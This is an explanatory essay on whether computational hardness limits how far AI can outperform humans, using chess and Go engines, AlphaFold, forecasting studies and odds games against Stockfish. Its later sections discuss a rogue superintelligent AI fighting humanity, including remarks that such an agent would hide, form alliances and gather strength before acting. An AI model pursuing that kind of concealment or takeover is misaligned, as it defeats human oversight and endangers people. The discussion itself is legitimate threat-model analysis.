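Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, was writing about jobs in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*. He argues that computers did not make mathematicians obsolete because each increase in computing power opened up new classes of problems, and people had to work out how to program them efficiently. Since some problems will provably always be challenging for computers, he expected such people to have work "at least for now". But the proofs apply equally to human mathematicians, so they don't favour people. His more recent doubts about AI have a different basis. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) reports that he expects AI to reach human level, but only after at least one "miracle", the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason about it.

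Gwern combines these ideas into one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult complexity classes.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
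6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. The arrival of intelligent machines will therefore have only small consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

### The counterexample

The reply from chess and Go also has a few simple steps:

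1. Chess and Go, generalised to boards of any size, are intractable.
2. Before engines overtook them, professionals had refined human play over generations.
3. Engines now play far better than the best professionals.
4. An intractable problem can therefore leave much room above refined human play.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern also quotes, explains why this is no paradox. If P and NP differ, that limits digital computers and plausibly brains as well, so it has no bearing on how humans and machines compare. To defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Engines likewise beat grandmasters without playing perfectly.

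The premise that chess and Go are intractable is true only under certain rules on repetition, and it concerns boards of growing size, so a critic could say that the real games were never intractable. The same objection applies to Naam's examples, because results about how travelling-salesman problems and protein folding scale don't show how hard any one delivery route or protein is. Anyone who rejects the counterexample for this reason must also reject the original argument.

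The premise that human play was refined is true in the sense that many talented people had worked on the game for a long time. But they hadn't come close to the limit of a human brain, since professional Go players improved their openings within a few years of starting to study engines. Vasik Rajlich, who programmed Rybka, said of the top chess grandmasters, "I am surprised how far they are from perfection."

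Aaronson's remark is about heuristics that evolved over a billion years, whereas people developed chess and Go heuristics recently, through culture. Myhrvold pointed out that both games are so hard for human brains that even the most talented people need years of practice. Running over rough terrain and interpreting body language come naturally to people, but he considered both nearly impossible for the machines of the time. Humans may be much closer to the limit at tasks like these, so the engines' success in chess and Go is weaker evidence about those tasks.

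Engines are clearly better than the best humans, but how much better depends on the unit of measurement. In chess, a thousand times as much computing lets an alpha-beta program look only about four plies deeper, but it can add about 600 rating points. Chess therefore supports the step in Gwern's reconstruction that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems. It contradicts the next step, because searching slightly deeper can bring a much greater reward.

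Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, uses chess to argue the other side. It concludes that exponential improvements in computing power and algorithms produced only linear improvement in chess programs, whose ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the ratio of a program's expected score to that of an opponent with a fixed rating. Whether progress looks slow or fast depends on whether it is measured by rating or by that ratio.

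### What the counterexample defeats

Chess and Go are clear counterexamples to the claim that intractable problems always leave little room above refined human heuristics. But they can't show that most hard problems leave as much room. The gap appears to be much smaller in checkers, which suggests that some hard problems leave less.

A defender could weaken the claim to say that intractable problems usually leave little room above humans. The complexity theorems would then no longer support the conclusion by themselves, and the defender would have to measure the room task by task. Gwern similarly concludes that anyone arguing that computing resources limit an AI would have to connect those resources to performance on many tasks, and that performance to economic, military or social outcomes.

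The engines' lead doesn't show how quickly an AI could improve itself, either. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff is unlikely. In his example, the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and tries 1,000 improvements to itself. At 12 hours of training and testing for each, one round would take 1.4 years, and the AI would be too large to run many tests in parallel.

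Hertling expects much of the effect of AI to come from copying. He guesses that there are a few hundred or a few thousand very strong human chess players, while millions of computers can run the best chess program. This is an objection to judging the effect of all AIs together by the ability of one, because the number of copies can matter even if each is only slightly better than a person. But copying helps most when there is a lot of separate work to do, since a million copies of an engine don't play a single game a million times better.

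### Contests magnify small differences

Chess and Go may exaggerate the value of better decisions because they are contests, in which a slightly better player can win nearly all the time. By contrast, an algorithm that finds a 2% shorter delivery route saves the company only that distance.

Go allows a direct comparison because players count territory. Shin seems to need about 18.5 points against KataGo, which is only about 5% of the board and not much more than the saving on the delivery route. But an engine estimated that those points gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start. If players were paid for each point of territory instead of for winning, the gap between Shin and KataGo would look modest.

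Gwern answers that many real situations also reward small advantages disproportionately. Athletes win races by fractions of a second. In a match of several games, a player with an advantage in each game has an even larger advantage in the match. Gwern calculates that an engine with a 94% chance of winning each game would win 99.8% of five-game matches, ignoring draws. The effect matters just as much for small advantages if the match is long enough.

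| Chance of winning each game | Match of 5 games | Match of 101 games | Match of 1,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repetition has this effect only because the winner of a match takes everything. A company that saves 2% on every delivery still saves 2% over the year. Gwern argues that even this would be a major advantage, since profit margins in shipping are only a few per cent of revenue. If a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 96, half of them for transport, a 2% saving on transport raises its profit from 4 to 4.96, or by 24%. The company would probably lose much of this gain once its rivals bought the same software, though its customers might then benefit from lower prices.

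Small advantages can also compound. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about 32% more money after 30 years. The same happens when a project needs several things to go right in a row, which Gwern calls a leaky pipeline. A project with five stages and an 80% chance of success at each succeeds 33% of the time, while one with a 90% chance at each succeeds 59% of the time. A chess game is much the same, because a player has to avoid a losing mistake on every move.

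Gwern also uses animal brains to argue that gains in intelligence can have large consequences even when returns diminish. Humans have 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as cats. Gwern suggests that the gap in behaviour between humans and other animals is smaller than the gap in neurons, yet humans have remade the planet. However, neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans but have not had a comparable effect.

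The objection holds against some uses of the chess and Go result. A large rating gap doesn't imply that better decisions would bring large gains everywhere, and repetition alone doesn't produce such gains. But competition and compounding are common enough outside games that small improvements can't be dismissed in general.

### Exact rules and unlimited practice

Engines can practise in a way that most tasks don't allow. According to VnExpress, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2024. A professional who plays 50 tournament games a year for 40 years plays 2,000. Each of Leela's games followed the same rules as a real one, cost almost nothing and had an indisputable result. A program that designs government policy can't try a billion versions of a policy to see which works best.

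Protein structure prediction is a counterexample from outside games, in the field Naam used to illustrate his argument. A typical protein has far too many possible shapes for a computer to search them all. *Introductory Notes* (2026), in the journal *Dædalus*, describes how DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from data to predict structures with accuracy comparable to experiments, without computationally intensive physical simulation. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold needed a large collection of proteins with known structures, but it didn't need an opponent or billions of practice games.

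Gwern adds that people can sometimes change a task to suit a machine. A warehouse robot may be worse than a worker at finding its way around, but it can use lines or barcodes on the floor to work out exactly where it is. Such changes make the lack of exact rules less of an obstacle where someone controls the environment, but they help little where conditions depend on rivals or the weather.

Other tasks may have outcomes that no solver can predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that uncertainty grows as a prediction reaches further into the future, until more computing no longer helps. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in the first measurements grow until the forecast is useless. The paper accepts that such limits exist but argues that humans may still be far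 from them.

The paper's evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's forecasting contests, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best of them, the "superforecasters", outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, they averaged 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, they had reached 0.07.

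Professional forecasting therefore left room for improvement, even by other humans. However, the questions had definite answers, and many were settled within months. In Tetlock's earlier study of long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who studied expert judgement, concluded that the task itself was impossible. Poor human performance can therefore mean that there is a lot of room above it or none.

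### Were chess and Go chosen because machines excel at them?

People discuss chess and Go in debates about AI partly because the machines won so clearly. If researchers had tried a hundred hard problems and only the two most dramatic successes had become famous, those two would be weak evidence about the other 98.

Shannon proposed his design for a chess program in 1950, 47 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Go was also a well-known challenge before AlphaGo, so nobody picked either game in hindsight.

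Selection could still have happened earlier, when people chose which games to play professionally and write engines for. Programmers liked board games because they had exact rules and clear results, the same features that later made self-play possible. Professional games also tend to be ones in which better players can show that they are better. A person can draw against any AI at tic-tac-toe, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out, and nobody holds a world championship in it. When the best engines began to draw nearly all their games, organisers switched to unbalanced openings to reduce draws. The games that attract professionals and engine developers therefore probably reveal differences in skill better than the average game does.

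This bias makes chess and Go a poor basis for estimating how much room a typical hard problem leaves above humans. It doesn't weaken the case against the claim that all hard problems leave little room, because a counterexample is valid however someone found it.

### When material outweighs skill

A much more skilled player can still lose to an opponent with a large enough advantage in resources. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested this by playing against Stockfish 14 with extra material on titotal's side. titotal had Lichess ratings of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 on the FIDE scale. Stockfish ran at the site's highest level, searching to depth 22 with one second per move.

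| Material Stockfish gave up | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | lost 1 of 10 games |
| Two bishops | won 2 of 4 |
| Rook | about 20 losses before the first draw, then about 30 more games before the first win |
| Knight | lost every game |

titotal's strategy was to avoid blunders and trade pieces. At queen odds, the human side starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. After the knights and bishops come off, it has 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An extra rook was less useful because it came into play late.

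The experiment was a response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared a fight between humanity and a superintelligent AI to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster, which the amateur can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, so it isn't obvious that intelligence would overcome every shortage of resources. titotal thinks some imbalance would always be too great to overcome, and that humans might have that large an advantage if they discovered a rogue AI early.

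The size of the experiment's handicap is misleading, though, because Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. Two extra bishops let a player rated about 1100 break even with an engine that titotal puts at 3549, so they appear to be worth about 2,450 rating points. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, about 600 for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, since weak players soon lose the extra piece. By that pattern, two bishops should be worth far less than 2,450 points to a player rated about 1100. Most of the difference probably arises because Stockfish uses its skill badly when it starts behind.

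The Leela odds bots showed how much an engine designed for odds could improve on this. A participant in the LessWrong discussion added Kaufman's March 2025 estimates of the Lichess blitz rating a person needs to break even with these bots at 5+3. They are 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds, with Leela playing White at queen and rook odds. At queen odds, even titotal's higher rating of 1600 is 950 points short, which gives an expected score of less than half a point in a hundred games. Adding the 600 points that Kaufman estimated for slow play at rook odds would raise the expected score to only about 12%, whereas titotal won about 90% of games against Stockfish.

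The narrower point about resources still holds. Kaufman still expected a typical international master to come out ahead at queen odds, so even the specialised bot can't overcome every handicap against a strong player. But offsetting a given difference in skill turned out to take much more material than the experiment suggested, and it may take more still as the bots improve.

Neither result shows how large an advantage humans would need outside chess. titotal acknowledges this, noting that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, but that the gap in resources could be far larger than a queen. Other participants object that an intelligent agent with few resources would hide, make alliances or gather strength before a fight, none of which is possible in chess. Speed would also matter more in real life, where neither side has to wait for the other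 to move.

### When the chess and Go result would carry over

For better decisions to bring an advantage like the one engines have over grandmasters, a task would need several properties. One is that much better answers exist than current methods find. This does not hold for the travelling-salesman tour of the world's cities, which was already so close to the shortest possible length that a more intelligent solver could barely shorten it.

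An inexact answer must also be useful. An engine can win with imperfect moves if they are better than its opponent's, but a codebreaker gains nothing from a key that is almost right. Gwern notes that intelligence agencies often get around this by stealing keys or tampering with hardware, which replaces a mathematical task with one where ordinary cleverness helps. If an opponent can choose the problem, the solver also has to perform well on unusual cases, as KataGo's losses to the adversary show.

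Better answers must also be learnable. According to Kahneman and Klein, learning them takes stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. In a 1992 survey of professions, James Shanteau classed weather forecasters and chess masters as good performers, and parole officers and intelligence analysts as bad ones. A forecaster learns within days whether a prediction was right, while an analyst may never find out. A machine could have the analyst's problem too, unless it can simulate the task or learn from a large record of past cases.

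A better solver can gain as much as chess engines do even when luck plays some part. Kahneman and Klein describe poker and warfare as highly regular but also very uncertain, meaning that better moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. For the gain to be that large, these advantages have to decide a contest or compound over time, and the solver can't start so far behind in resources that good decisions no longer matter.
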